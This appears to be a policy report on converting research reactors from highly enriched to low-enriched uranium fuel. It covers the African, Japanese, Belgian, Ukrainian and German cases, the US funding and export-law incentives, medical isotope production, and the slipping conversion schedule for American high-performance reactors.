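In Ghana, the operator submitted more than twenty documents to the regulator, including plans for fire safety, security, radiation protection and transport, and then answered its requests for more information. The regulator, which had only recently become independent of the commission that runs the reactor, gave its approvals in stages. Nigeria's regulator issued separate permits for importing the casks and the LEU, storing and transporting nuclear material, and exporting the HEU. It also checked Argonne's conversion safety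 analysis. To prepare for this work, it had nominated staff in 2011 for IAEA fellowships at Argonne. The training gave a small agency skills it needed, but it also meant the reviewers had learned from the laboratory whose analysis they were reviewing.

### Who made the fuel and who paid

The China Institute of Atomic Energy made the LEU cores and tested each one at almost no power before shipping it. Its staff then traveled to Africa to load the fuel and start up the reactor. The United States provided computer codes, training and containers for shipping the fresh fuel. Sosny, a Russian company, built the equipment for lifting out the old core and arranged its flight to China, while Czech companies supplied the inner transport cask. Ghana prepared the site, which included installing a new overhead crane, building a concrete platform and resurfacing a road.

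The US Department of Energy, the IAEA and China sponsored the Ghanaian project. Nigeria also had support from Norway and the United Kingdom, according to the IAEA's *Nigeria Converts its Research Reactor from HEU to LEU Fuel* (2018). According to an interview in Trust Radio's *Why Nigeria's research reactor was converted to LEU*, a new core would have cost Nigeria millions of dollars, which it did not have, so the United States paid the Chinese manufacturer instead of giving Nigeria cash.

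The United States handled converting the reactor and removing its HEU as two projects, each led by a different national laboratory. The Nigerian operator signed an agreement with Argonne in November 2015 for the conversion and another with Idaho National Laboratory in May 2016 for the removal (Ahmed and Jonah 2018, *Conversion of Nigeria's MNSR And Lessons Learned From Operator Perspective*).

### Exchanging the cores

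Removing Ghana's core took ten days, most of them spent on preparation. Sosny's engineers set up the lifting equipment at a practice site, tested it and trained the Ghanaian staff, who then demonstrated the procedure to the IAEA and the regulator. IAEA inspectors broke their seal on the reactor on the eighth day. Workers took out the control rod on the ninth day and lifted the core into a shielded container on the tenth. Police and the military guarded the container at a nearby waste facility for about seven weeks. A team then moved the core into the transport cask and dried it under vacuum for about twenty hours, and the inspectors sealed the cask.

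The new fuel had not arrived when the old core came out. The Chinese team reached Accra more than ten months later, in July 2017, and took ten days to assemble the fuel, load it and start a chain reaction. Measurements and a gradual rise to full power took another four weeks. Ghana's reactor had been out of use since July 1, 2016, and most of that time was spent waiting for fuel.

Nigeria's exchange went much faster. The equipment came from Ghana, and the trucks reached the site at six in the morning. Workers had removed and packed the HEU core by six that evening, and an IAEA inspector sealed the cask by ten. The LEU core went in eight days later. *Conversion of the Nigerian MNSR to Low Enriched Uranium Fuel* (Morman and Puig, 2019) reports that the operator first raised the reactor above zero power on November 22 and reached full power in early December. The exchange took just over six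 weeks, from the removal of the old core to its arrival in China.

Inspectors also checked that the new fuel was LEU. In Nigeria, a handheld instrument measured an enrichment of 12.63%, close to the nominal 13%. Afterward, an IAEA safety mission asked for further improvements to the reactor's organization and safety documents. Adedoyin complained that the project had taken from 2012 to 2018, and that the Chinese team wrote its preliminary reports in Chinese, so the operator had to have them translated before submitting them.

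The first chain reaction is the first real test of the calculations. For Ghana's reactor, engineers had calculated that 339 pins would give an excess reactivity of 4.32 mk. In the Chinese trial, 334 pins gave 4.00 mk, and the final core has 335. In reactors whose fuel comes in separate elements, operators can make this comparison gradually. At the 250-kilowatt NRAD reactor in Idaho, they added most of the elements four at a time and used measurements to predict how many would start the chain reaction. The prediction from the measurements was 53.6, compared with a calculated 52, give or take 4. *NRAD HEU to LEU Conversion* (2024) reports that the reactor started with 56, at the upper edge of the calculated range.

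### Two harder cases: Kyoto and BR2

Kyoto University's critical assembly has three cores, and its conversion project began in the late 2000s. Standard silicide fuel suited the core that uses water to slow its neutrons. No existing LEU fuel suited the other two, which use solid materials instead, so the United States and Japan developed one from uranium-molybdenum. According to the National Nuclear Security Administration's *111th reactor conversion advances nuclear nonproliferation and innovation in partnership with Japan* (2025), a South Korean institute turned the alloy into powder. Framatome pressed the powder into small pieces and clad hundreds of them in aluminum. The swelling that has kept uranium-molybdenum out of more powerful reactors hardly matters at a critical assembly's very low power.

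The National Nuclear Security Administration's *NNSA converts its 110th research reactor following decade-long effort in Japan* (2024) lists the design, transport and regulatory approval of the fuel among Kyoto's problems. The assembly shut down in 2021, when the operators removed the irradiated HEU. The water-cooled reactors in Africa restarted within weeks of receiving their fuel. Kyoto's first core had its LEU by November 2024 and the other two by December 2025, but the facility was then still waiting for the Japanese regulator's permission to restart.

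The difficulty at BR2 in Belgium is different, because the safety analysis has to cover all the ways its operators use the reactor. They run seven cycles a year of about 30 days each and can rearrange the core between cycles to suit different users, whereas a miniature reactor has one core that runs in much the same way for decades. *Operating Reactor on Lower Enriched Nuclear Fuel* (Hale 2026) reports that more than a dozen Argonne specialists have supported the conversion over a decade. BR2 also produces about a quarter of the world's molybdenum-99, so a year-long shutdown like Ghana's would soon affect hospitals.

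BR2's operator, the research center SCK CEN, has to show that the new fuel is as safe as the old and that the reactor will perform as well with it, according to World Nuclear News' *Belgian research reactor tests high-performance LEU fuel*. SCK CEN's earlier statement, *BR2 uses low-enriched uranium as fuel*, gave 2026 as the expected conversion date. The center submitted the safety assessment only in April of that year, according to Dalton (2026), *SCK CEN Submits Safety Dossier For New Fuel At Belgium's BR2*, and now hopes for approval in 2027. Until then, BR2 depends on HEU from the United States, which approved its most recent export license for the reactor in May 2023, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials.

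### How conversion affects research

Supporters of conversion say it does little harm to research. Nigeria's reactor offers a test of this because researchers measured its neutrons before and after conversion. *Implication of Conversion of MNSR from HEU to LEU on Neutron Flux* (Anas, Jonah and colleagues, 2023) reports the ratio of slow neutrons to faster ones, which affects how well activation analysis works. The team found the ratio by irradiating thin pieces of gold, zinc and zirconium. It was 19.2 with HEU and 19.7 with LEU in an inner sample tube, and 48.3 and 48.6 in an outer tube. Both differences are within the measurement error, and the team concluded that conversion had little or no effect on the reactor's usefulness for this work.

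The ratio describes the mix of neutrons, not their number. The number depends on the increase in power, from 31 to 34 kilowatts according to Anas and colleagues, which makes up for a loss of roughly 10%. Users of the Nigerian reactor probably lost nothing, but only because the designers had room to raise the power.

At Rhode Island's 2-megawatt reactor, which converted in 1993, the supply of slow neutrons increased. *Thermal neutron measurements of the Rhode Island Nuclear Science Center reactor* (1995) also reports more places to irradiate samples. Besides replacing the fuel, the engineers made the core more compact and surrounded it with beryllium, which reflects neutrons. In *The Rhode Island Nuclear Science Center Conversion from HEU to LEU Fuel*, Tehan attributes the gain to the greater number of neutrons leaking out of the compact core. The same redesign might also have helped an HEU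 core. The case shows that a conversion can be a good occasion to improve an old reactor. The US Department of Energy paid for the conversion and some separate upgrades.

The Pakistan Research Reactor similarly switched from 93% to 20% enriched uranium in October 1991 and raised its power from 5 to 9 megawatts. Butt (1994) found that it performed within design limits, but because its power increased so much, the result provides little evidence about the effect of the fuel alone.

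Other reports compare the new core mainly with predictions. Hartman, Matos and colleagues found that measurements agreed very well with predictions at Oregon State University, where the only changes to the facility were new fuel and reflector elements. *Loading and initial start-up testing of the low-enrichment uranium core* reports good general agreement at Ohio State University, whose conversion began in 1985 with money from the Department of Energy and the university. These results are a reason to trust the calculations for other reactors, but they do not show that researchers have as many neutrons as before, because the prediction itself may have been for slightly worse performance.

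Conversion reduced the excess reactivity of the NRAD reactor in Idaho from $0.93 to $0.17 at full power, although the old and new cores both had 60 fuel elements. (Engineers measure reactivity in dollars, and at one dollar a chain reaction can grow too fast for ordinary control.) Excess reactivity is the reserve that lets operators burn more fuel or put neutron-absorbing experiments near the core. Operators can restore some of it by adding fuel if the core has space.

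Time out of service can matter more to researchers than losing a few percent of the neutrons. Ghana's users had no reactor for a year. Users of Kyoto's reactor, which trained students from around the world, had been without it for about four years by the end of 2025. Comparisons of neutron flux before and after conversion don't account for this downtime.

For low-power reactors, the claim holds up fairly well if someone pays for the redesign or extra power and the new fuel arrives on time. There is much less evidence for high-performance reactors, where most figures are still calculations. McKibben, Kutikkad and colleagues (2010), in *Summary of the University of Missouri Research Reactor HEU to LEU Fuel*, calculated that Missouri's reactor would have to run at 12 megawatts on LEU instead of its present 10. It would then have to remove another 2 megawatts of heat from a core of only 33 liters.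 Nigeria's reactor, by comparison, needed about 4 more kilowatts to maintain its neutron flux.

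## What operators were offered and what pressed them to accept

Converting could require an operator to get new fuel, spend years on analysis, lose working time and accept fewer neutrons. The help the United States offered depended on the operator. American universities could get nearly everything free, while operators in richer foreign countries generally had to buy their own fuel. One institute in Ukraine received an entire new research facility in exchange for its HEU. Pressure to convert was heaviest on operators who needed regular deliveries of American HEU.

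### What the United States would pay for

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian reactors, gave a detailed account of the costs in *Limiting the Use of Highly Enriched Uranium* (1986), its rule on converting American research reactors. It said that federal funding could cover:

- the new LEU fuel
- the remaining value of any HEU fuel that a commercial operator gave up
- the work of exchanging the fuel
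- reasonable revenue losses from the shutdown, and from higher fuel costs afterward
- transport of the old and new fuel
- safety analyses and licensing documents
- protection of the old HEU until it reached another site

The Department of Energy already supplied universities with fuel on loan, so a university that converted gave up nothing it had paid for. The commission also waived its own fees for conversion. Many operators also worried that opponents of a reactor could demand a public hearing on any change to its license, and several universities said they could not afford to fight such a case. The commission therefore decided to issue each conversion as an order and have its own staff defend it, so the operator could stay out of the hearing. It believed that with these measures the costs to operators could be "virtually eliminated".

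Foreign operators got less. Argonne offered them joint studies of their reactors' performance, safety and operating costs on LEU. *The U.S. RERTR Program Status and Progress* (Travelli, 1997) reports that Argonne had worked on such studies for about 29 reactors in 18 countries by the end of 1996. Operators then had to buy the uranium and pay a manufacturer to turn it into fuel, so many were paying for a fuel that, at best, did the same job as the old one.

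For poorer countries, the United States sometimes paid for the core as well, as it did in Nigeria. Countries with Soviet-supplied HEU had other demands. In *The Hard Cases*, a 2008 study of HEU in Ukraine and Belarus, Potter and Nurick found that host countries wanted guaranteed fuel for the converted reactor, money for the HEU they gave up, and help with spent fuel and radioactive waste. Some also feared losing their place in international research. A late-2007 plan for the Sosny research center near Minsk addressed several of these concerns. Belarus would send 44 kilograms of fresh HEU fuel to Russia, which would dilute it and return it as LEU for a new critical assembly. The United States would pay the costs and arrange a research project for Sosny's scientists.

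### Taking back spent fuel

An operator whose storage pool was filling up might value the removal of spent fuel more than a cheaper core. The United States accepted spent fuel from foreign reactors until late 1988, when the policy allowing this expired. It then phased out reprocessing at its Savannah River plant in South Carolina, which had handled the fuel.

This left operators who had already converted with a poor bargain. In 1994 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, reported in *Nuclear Nonproliferation* that these operators had spent heavily to adopt a fuel with lower performance and higher costs. The program, by contrast, had aimed to avoid significant penalties. Energy officials admitted to GAO that some operators might go back to HEU, possibly from Russia, if the United States did not resume taking their spent fuel.

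The United States resumed taking back research reactor fuel in 1996 under a policy that covered the next 13 years. Travelli reported that four shipments had brought back about 900 fuel assemblies by the fall of 1997. High-income countries had to pay a fee. In 2004 GAO found that operators in 11 of the 23 countries still holding American HEU had not agreed to return all of it, partly because of the cost of conversion. The Department of Energy was considering extra incentives.

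### The Kharkiv neutron source

The Kharkiv Institute of Physics and Technology in eastern Ukraine held up to 75 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90%. It may also have had 30 to 40 kilograms of scrap at lower enrichments, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Ukraine pledged to remove all HEU by 2012* (2010). The HEU was in bulk form, including powder and scrap, and dated from Soviet research that included power systems for spacecraft. By 2008 the institute hardly used the material. It had little money for experiments, and most of the people qualified to do them had retired.

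Potter and Nurick drew on interviews with Ukrainian scientists and officials to explain why the institute still wanted to keep its HEU. Having HEU gave the institute a special status, which made it harder for the government to cut off its electricity over unpaid bills. The HEU also attracted foreign attention and money. In 2004 a review involving five government bodies concluded that Ukraine should not give up the material.

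The United States had reportedly offered to spend $4 million on an LEU-fueled critical assembly. One institute staff member called this a "fantasy" and saw little benefit in the equipment without a larger research plan. There was also distrust from an earlier deal. In 1998 Washington had persuaded Ukraine to withdraw from a nuclear power project at Bushehr in Iran by promising aid and investment for the Kharkiv region, and many residents felt that what arrived never came close to replacing the lost contracts and jobs. Ukrainian officials suggested that the institute would probably give up its HEU for a bigger package that included a program of work as well as equipment.

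Negotiations over such a package were under way by 2008. A leaked American diplomatic cable published by Scoop describes a protocol from May of that year under which the institute prepared a cost estimate and a scientific case for a neutron source. The source uses an accelerator to fire electrons at a target, which gives off neutrons. LEU around the target multiplies the neutrons but cannot sustain a chain reaction on its own.

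The deal became a presidential matter in April 2010, when Viktor Yanukovych promised to remove all of Ukraine's HEU by March 2012. In return, Barack Obama promised money and technical help for Ukraine's research facilities, as World Nuclear News' *US, Ukraine follow up on security pledge* reported. The White House's *Ukraine Highly Enriched Uranium Removal* (2012) gives the amounts removed:

| Date | Site | HEU removed |
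|---|---|---|
| May 2010 | Kyiv | 56 kg, spent fuel |
| December 2010 | Kharkiv | 16 kg, fresh |
| December 2010 | Sevastopol | 25 kg, fresh |
| December 2010 | Kyiv | 10 kg, fresh |
| Announced March 2012 | Two remaining sites | 128 kg |

The total was 234 kilograms, allowing for rounding. The White House did not say how much of the last 128 kilograms came from Kharkiv. If the earlier estimates of Kharkiv's stock were right, most of its HEU left in this final round. By then the United States had completed the main stages of building the neutron source. After the experience of 1998, it probably helped that Ukraine could see construction under way before giving up most of the material.

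The agreement let Ukraine keep a small amount of HEU for basic research and work on the neutron source, and the project's director confirmed that some had stayed at Kharkiv after the removal, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Small amount of HEU remained in Ukraine* (2012).

American Security Project's *Ukrainian Uranium* said the new facility would cost $25 million and the whole agreement more than $60 million. World Nuclear News' *Ukraine unveils new nuclear research facility* reported that the American contribution eventually exceeded $70 million. That is more than 17 times the value of the critical assembly first offered, and nearly $1 million for each of the estimated 75 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium at Kharkiv.

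The United States had promised to have the neutron source fully operational by 2014 but missed that date. Scientists stopped their experiments after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and put the facility into long-term shutdown. IAEA inspectors visited that November and found heavy damage from shelling, but no sign that radioactive material had escaped or that anyone had diverted declared nuclear material (World Nuclear News' *IAEA experts assess damage to Kharkiv nuclear research facility*). By September 2025, Russian munitions had damaged the laboratory 74 times, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Russian strikes hit Kharkiv's Neutron Source* (2025). In March 2026, an attack on a nearby substation cut the laboratory off from the grid for about two days.

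Ukraine has gotten little use out of the machine it received. The benefit to the United States has lasted longer, because nearly all of the HEU had left a site that is now 22 kilometers from the front line.

### The 1986 rule for American reactors

The commission had authority over American reactors, so it could order them to convert. Its 1986 rule required new research reactors to use LEU unless they had a purpose that only HEU could serve. Existing reactors had to convert only if an acceptable fuel existed and a federal agency certified that it had the money to pay for the conversion. Without that certificate, an operator only had to submit a new proposal every 12 months, which could just state that there was no funding. The rule set no deadline for conversion.

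The commission had several reasons for regulating so lightly. The Atomic Energy Act required it to impose only the minimum necessary regulation on research reactors, and it considered the remaining risk of theft too small to need a fixed date. It also hoped that American conversions would set an example for foreign operators. The State Department expected the example to have only a marginal effect, and saw no significant nonproliferation benefit in converting reactors whose first load of fuel was meant to last their whole lives. The commission still applied the rule to these reactors, which made up 16 of the 28 affected.

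Nine of the university reactors had converted by the end of 1996. GAO (2004) found that six university reactors could have switched to an available LEU fuel, but the Department of Energy had not provided the money. No university reactor had converted since 2000. GAO recommended giving the six a higher priority, and it now lists that recommendation as implemented.

The funding condition protected universities from conversion costs they could not pay. It also meant that the legal duty to convert had no practical force whenever the government failed to fund it. The rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations, under *Limitations on the use of highly enriched uranium (HEU)*, in July 2026.

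### The 1992 conditions on exports

The commission could not order a foreign reactor to convert, but it decided whether American HEU could leave the country. In 1992 Congress restricted these exports by adopting an amendment from then-Representative Charles Schumer. His legislative director, Alan Kuperman, drafted it. This history comes from a statement by the Nuclear Proliferation Prevention Project at the University of Texas, which Kuperman now coordinates (NPPP 2021).

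Under the amendment, the commission may license HEU for a research reactor's fuel or targets only if:

1. no LEU fuel or target can be used in that reactor;
2. the recipient has promised to switch to LEU whenever it can be used;
3. the US government is actively developing an LEU fuel or target for that reactor.

The U.S. Code's *Further restrictions on exports* also defines when a fuel "can be used". The RERTR program must have qualified the fuel, and the reactor must be able to use it for the "large majority" of its experiments and isotope production without a "large percentage increase" in its total operating cost. The law gives no figure for either phrase, so an operator facing a serious loss of performance could still argue that an LEU fuel was unsuitable.

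An operator who needed more HEU now had to promise to switch to LEU to get a license. The amendment also put pressure on Washington, which could keep supplying HEU only while it funded research on a replacement. In 1997, soon after American fuel development resumed, Travelli pointed out that this work satisfied one of the export conditions.

The incentives for operators were less consistent. An operator who wanted HEU had good reason to support research on LEU fuel, because the research kept HEU exports legal. But those exports would have to stop once a usable LEU fuel qualified, so the operator had less reason to want the research to finish quickly.

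### Medical isotopes: an exemption, then a ban

Producers of molybdenum-99 irradiated targets that contained HEU, in addition to any HEU in the reactor's fuel. In some cases the targets needed about as much HEU as the fuel did. GAO reported that by 2004 one reactor had switched to LEU targets for small-scale production, but that large producers feared the cost of switching would be prohibitive.

In 2005 Congress exempted isotope producers in Canada, Belgium, France, Germany and the Netherlands from Schumer's three conditions for receiving HEU. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2006) wrote this exemption into the export rules. The producers could irradiate HEU targets only in a reactor that already ran on LEU fuel or had an agreement with the United States to convert when it could. The law therefore eased the pressure to convert targets but still encouraged reactor operators to convert their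 fuel.

American hospitals depended on these imports. The United States used roughly half the world's molybdenum-99 but made none between 1989 and 2018, according to Physics Today's *DOE medical isotope campaign nears completion* (2022). A single Canadian reactor met half of American demand until 2018. Cutting off that reactor's HEU before there was another source of molybdenum-99 could have left patients without scans.

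The American Medical Isotopes Production Act of 2012 tried to deal with both problems. It banned HEU exports for isotope production from January 2020, but allowed the government to delay the ban by up to six years. Before the ban could begin, the secretaries of energy and health had to certify that the supply of molybdenum-99 made without HEU was enough to meet patients' needs. Once the ban was in force, Congress could still approve a suspension of up to 12 months during a critical shortage.

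The secretary of energy postponed the ban for up to two years by certifying that supplies were still insufficient, in a notice published in January 2020 (Department of Energy, 2020). The commission issued the last license for target material, for 4.5 kilograms, in April 2020. The two secretaries certified on December 20, 2021 that supplies were now sufficient, and their certification took effect on January 2, 2022 (Department of Energy, 2021).

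Meanwhile the government awarded $256 million to seven companies that wanted to make molybdenum-99 in the United States without HEU, and required them to match the money. NorthStar received $102 million, SHINE $75 million and Niowave $28 million. National laboratories got another $152 million to give technical help to any company that wanted it. Under the act, the government also offered producers LEU from its stocks and a place to send radioactive waste they could not dispose of commercially, though it charged for both.

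Three of the seven companies abandoned their plans and returned part of their awards. Executives at NorthStar and SHINE told Physics Today that the money had sped up their work but had not necessarily been essential. Niowave's president said his company would probably have stayed out of the business without the money.

Buyers received a smaller incentive. From 2013, Medicare, the US public health insurance program for older people, paid hospitals an extra $10 for each outpatient dose of technetium-99m made without HEU. CMS's *CY 2025 Medicare Hospital Outpatient Prospective Payment System* (2024) explains that the payment covered the added cost of the HEU-free product and would end after 2025 because supplies no longer depended on HEU. A new $10 payment with a different purpose replaced it in 2026. It applies only if at least half of the molybdenum-99 comes from the United States, according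 to ASNC's *CMS Finalizes Hospital Outpatient Payments for 2026*.

By October 2021, according to Kuperman, all four major foreign producers had developed and qualified LEU targets and were using them, so the ban had little left to stop when it took effect. The producers had known since 2012 that the ban was coming. That may well have been enough to make them switch, but buyers were also now paying more for product made without HEU. Fear of losing American uranium is unlikely to explain why the South African producer switched, because South Africa had its own HEU from dismantled nuclear weapons.

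### Why refueling gave suppliers leverage

A high-power reactor uses up its fuel and must keep ordering more. Each order gives the supplier another chance to set conditions, and the supplier can do so without seizing anything or entering the site. The operator also has something to gain from each delivery. The same government that can refuse the HEU is offering help with a fuel that would make further HEU licenses unnecessary. (AI chips need no such regular resupply, so their makers would have fewer occasions to set terms.)

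BR2 in Belgium uses 20 to 30 kilograms of HEU a year, according to Kuperman. Its operator, SCK CEN, cannot run the reactor for long without either a new American license or a qualified LEU fuel. The reactor at the Institut Laue-Langevin in Grenoble also depends on American HEU, and in 2022 its operator was asking for 130 kilograms. The institute said this would last through 2026, while Kuperman thought it would last through 2028. The longer the stock lasts, the more time the operator has before it must renew its promises.

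This leverage disappears when a reactor already has enough fuel, and operators of reactors with lifetime cores may never need to order more. GAO found that in 2004, 20 foreign reactors using American HEU could technically have converted to LEU, but 14 of them had no plans to do so. Their operators had enough HEU and either did not want to pay for conversion or could not afford it.

An operator may also find another supplier. The United States suspended HEU exports to South Africa in 1975 in protest at its nuclear weapons program. The operators of the SAFARI-1 research reactor at Pelindaba cut its power from 20 megawatts to 5 and ran it for far fewer hours. But South Africa was already building an enrichment plant, and from 1981 it fueled the reactor with domestic uranium enriched to 45%. The cutoff seriously disrupted the reactor's work for several years but did not end its use of HEU. Few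 other countries could have made their own HEU, although in the early 1990s Russia was a possible source for operators without an enrichment plant.

### Whether money or supply mattered more

Nigeria converted its reactor in exchange for money. The United States could not pressure it by withholding fuel, because the original core had come from China and would have lasted for decades.

SCK CEN, which operates BR2, needed American HEU every few years and could get it only by promising to convert. Until 2022, the isotope exemption gave it another reason to keep that promise, because producers could send HEU targets only to reactors that had converted or agreed to convert. SCK CEN also had Argonne's help. The threat to its fuel supply explains why it committed to LEU better than it explains the timing of the conversion, because BR2 could not convert without a suitable fuel.

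GAO's 2004 findings, the broadest evidence available, suggest that money was the more common obstacle. Six American universities were legally required to convert and had a usable fuel, and were waiting only for funds. The 14 foreign operators without plans to convert had enough HEU to ignore the export conditions, and the cost of converting was a reason to do so. A generous offer might have persuaded many of them to convert, while a stricter export law would have had no effect until their stocks ran low.

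The history of isotope production suggests the opposite. Large producers were worried about costs in 2004 and won an exemption the next year. They adopted LEU targets after Congress set an end date for exports. But grants to their American competitors and the Medicare payment began at about the same time, so the effect of the ban is hard to isolate.

Kharkiv had no need for fresh HEU, so the United States could only raise its offer. Between the rejection of the critical assembly and the 2010 agreement, the offer grew, but Ukraine also got a new president and Obama took up the issue himself, as Potter and Nurick had urged the White House to do two years earlier. They had warned that equipment alone would not win over people who doubted that the United States would keep its side of the bargain.

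Money probably mattered at more sites, since it could persuade operators that had plenty of HEU or no use for more. For heavy users such as BR2, the supply conditions kept the operator committed to conversion through the decades when no suitable LEU fuel existed, which a grant could not easily do.

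## Reactors that have not converted

The operators that still use HEU have different reasons. In the United States and France, several have agreed to convert but have no qualified fuel to switch to. The Technical University of Munich designed a new reactor around HEU while the United States was urging operators to stop using it. Russia makes its own HEU, so no foreign supplier can attach conditions to a delivery.

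NNSA lists nine facilities due to switch to the new dense fuels. The table also includes Kazakhstan's IGR reactor and Russia's domestic fleet. The power figures for the first five facilities come from Wilson, Cole and colleagues.

| Reactor | Thermal power | Why it still uses HEU |
|---|---|---|
| MITR, Massachusetts Institute of Technology | 6 MW | No qualified fuel |
| MURR, University of Missouri | 10 MW | No qualified fuel |
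| NBSR, National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | 20 MW | No qualified fuel |
| Advanced Test Reactor, Idaho | 250 MW | No qualified fuel |
| Critical assembly of the Advanced Test Reactor | Almost none | Waiting for the same fuel |
| High Flux Isotope Reactor, Oak Ridge | 85 MW | No qualified fuel |
| High Flux Reactor, Institut Laue-Langevin, France | 58 MW | No qualified fuel |
| BR2, Belgium | Up to 100 MW | Waiting for the regulator |
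| FRM II, Germany | 20 MW | Designed for HEU, and no qualified fuel |
| IGR, Kazakhstan | Pulsed | LEU graphite fuel in development |
| Russia's domestic reactors (41 in 2016) | Various | Low priority for the government |

### Reactors waiting for a fuel

The American program includes six high-performance reactors, counting the critical assembly in Idaho. Most of the obstacles that delayed other conversions hardly apply to them. The federal government funds the work, and staff at the Missouri reactor helped design its LEU core. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1986 rule requires the reactors at MIT, Missouri and NIST to convert only once an acceptable fuel exists. The other three belong to the Department of Energy, which also runs the conversion program.

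These reactors need more uranium per cubic centimeter than any qualified LEU fuel can hold. A solid foil would hold enough, but it is hard to manufacture. Wilson, Bojanowski and colleagues (2024) reported in *Advances in Research and Test Reactor Plate Stability for LEU Conversion* that preliminary designs for the foil fuel elements were complete. Manufacturers still have to show that they can make them reliably, and regulators have to approve the fuel.

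The reactor at the Institut Laue-Langevin in Grenoble is in a similar position. Its core is a single ring-shaped fuel element, so designers cannot spread the extra uranium over additional elements. According to Physics Today, it and BR2 were the only reactors outside the United States still running on American-supplied HEU in 2016. If the Belgian regulator approves BR2's new fuel, the French reactor will be the only one left in that group.

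Some critics think the lack of a substitute fuel is not a good enough reason for a reactor to keep using weapon-grade fuel. Miles Pomper of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies has argued that the work at MIT's reactor is not distinctive enough to justify the risk. That argument is harder to make about the reactor at Oak Ridge, which gives American researchers their most intense reactor-made neutrons, or about the Advanced Test Reactor, where much of the testing of LEU fuel takes place.

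Two other American reactors were not on the conversion schedule in 2016. One was General Electric's Nuclear Test Reactor in California, whose owner had just begun talks with NNSA. The other was TREAT, an Idaho reactor that tests how fuel behaves in sudden bursts of power. It was about to restart after a long shutdown and would convert when a suitable LEU fuel became available.

### The slipping schedule

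In 2009 NNSA expected to finish the whole conversion program by 2018. By April 2016 it expected to convert the American reactors between 2026 and 2032 and, by 2035, the two European reactors that used American HEU. In those seven years, the estimated time remaining for the American reactors had grown from nine years to sixteen. NNSA planned to convert Missouri's reactor first, MIT's in 2027 and Oak Ridge's last. None of the six American reactors had converted by December 2026.

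Anne Harrington, then head of nonproliferation at NNSA, told Physics Today that the technical problems were greater than expected. Alan Kuperman partly blamed mismanagement, because the Department of Energy had spent years developing fuels that manufacturers then found they could not make. These explanations overlap, since the program set a 2005 target for uranium-molybdenum fuel before anyone had tested full-size plates.

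Peter Hanlon, another NNSA official, said in 2016 that more money would not speed up the work. Funding cuts could still stop it, and in June 2025 the Department of Energy (2025) proposed ending the conversion of all six American reactors. It requested no new funds for the conversions in fiscal year 2026, which began that October, and planned to use leftover money to finish the irradiations under way and document the data. It cited "current higher priority national security work" elsewhere in NNSA.

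The proposal would have cut the budget line for reactor conversion and uranium supply from $143.2 million to $63.4 million. The department attributed the decrease to ending the high-performance program, which suggests that these six reactors accounted for more than half of the line's funding. Other conversions would have continued.

Congress rejected the cut and provided $143.2 million for 2026, almost exactly the previous year's amount, according to the Department of Energy's budget request for 2027, *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation*. The department now plans to spend the additional money on the high-performance reactors through fiscal year 2027. In June 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission scheduled a two-day closed meeting with NNSA on qualifying and manufacturing the new fuel and on converting the reactors at MIT, NIST and Missouri (NRC's *Closed Meeting with DOE NNSA on HEU to LEU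 Conversion* (2026)).

So the program survived, but its schedule is uncertain. The 2027 request is for $117.8 million, and its description of the conversion work gives no completion date for any of the six reactors. It projects $130.4 million for 2028, rising to $138.4 million in 2031. Those sums also cover recovering scrap uranium to fuel new commercial reactors, so they give little indication of how much money the six will get. The department is also working with Missouri and NIST to design new reactors that would be harder to misuse for weapons, which might eventually make some conversions unnecessary.

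A finish in 2032 now looks optimistic. The 2016 schedule assumed steady work, but the department has since tried to close the program. Even a brief threat of closure can harm the program, because specialists may look for other jobs and a manufacturer has less reason to invest in a production line for a fuel that may have no buyers.

### The proposal to use 45% fuel in the meantime

In the 2016 report that described these delays, the National Academies proposed that the American reactors switch from weapon-grade fuel to silicide fuel enriched to 45% as an interim step, and then to LEU when the new fuel was ready. The Academies found that all six reactors could run on the interim fuel with no loss of performance.

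The density formula for LEU fuel helps explain why this could work. Going from 93% to 45% enrichment multiplies the required uranium density by only 2.1, compared with 4.7 for LEU. At 45%, ordinary silicide can therefore replace HEU fuel with a uranium density of up to about 2.3 g/cm³, before allowing for the extra uranium-238. At 19.75%, the limit is about 1.0 g/cm³. A reactor whose HEU fuel falls between these limits could use 45% silicide fuel, which manufacturers already know how to make. The operators would still have needed new tests at high power.

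Security would have improved only partly, because uranium enriched to 45% is still HEU. A significant quantity is about 27 kilograms of uranium at 93% enrichment and 56 kilograms at 45%, so a thief would need to take roughly twice as much material, and it would make a much worse weapon. But a reactor needs about as much uranium-235 as before to do the same work, so the number of significant quantities passing through it each year would hardly change.

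Kuperman objected that the interim step would undermine the effort to end HEU use. He argued that operators who had just changed fuel would be reluctant to do it again, and that designers of new reactors might treat 45% enrichment as acceptable. He also argued that the US Navy's reactor program, which had begun to look into LEU for ships, would not adopt fuel less enriched than that used in civilian research reactors.

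His first objection is the most convincing. A second change of fuel would mean repeating the whole conversion process, and an operator that had already converted once could say that the worst of the danger was gone. Munich's use of silicide with HEU is a loose precedent for his worry about new reactors. The effect on the Navy is much more speculative because its reactors have their own requirements.

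NNSA was still reviewing the recommendation when Physics Today asked about it. The department did not adopt it. Its budget documents for 2026 and 2027 describe converting the reactors directly from HEU to LEU, and all six still run on weapon-grade fuel.

The harm from waiting looks greater now than it did in 2016. Kuperman was comparing a partial reduction with a full conversion that was due to begin in ten years. Those ten years have passed without either. Nobody knows how long testing and licensing the 45% fuel would have taken, but with it some of these reactors might have stopped using weapon-grade uranium by now.

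### Munich's FRM II

The operator of FRM II, which has run since 2005, chose HEU before the reactor was built. The 20-megawatt core is very compact, so it produces an intense neutron field from fairly modest power. During planning, Argonne's engineers worked out an alternative with a larger LEU core running at higher power. The university rejected it, arguing that a redesign would add cost and delay and give researchers a worse neutron source.

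American export law was meant for such a situation, but it could only block exports of American uranium. Russia supplied the HEU instead, so the United States lost its strongest means of pressure before the reactor started up.

Pressure from within Germany lasted longer. In 2001 the federal government and the state of Bavaria agreed that FRM II would switch to fuel enriched to no more than 50% by the end of 2010. The National Academies later proposed a similar partial step for American reactors. FRM II missed that deadline and a second one, which the two governments set for the end of 2018.

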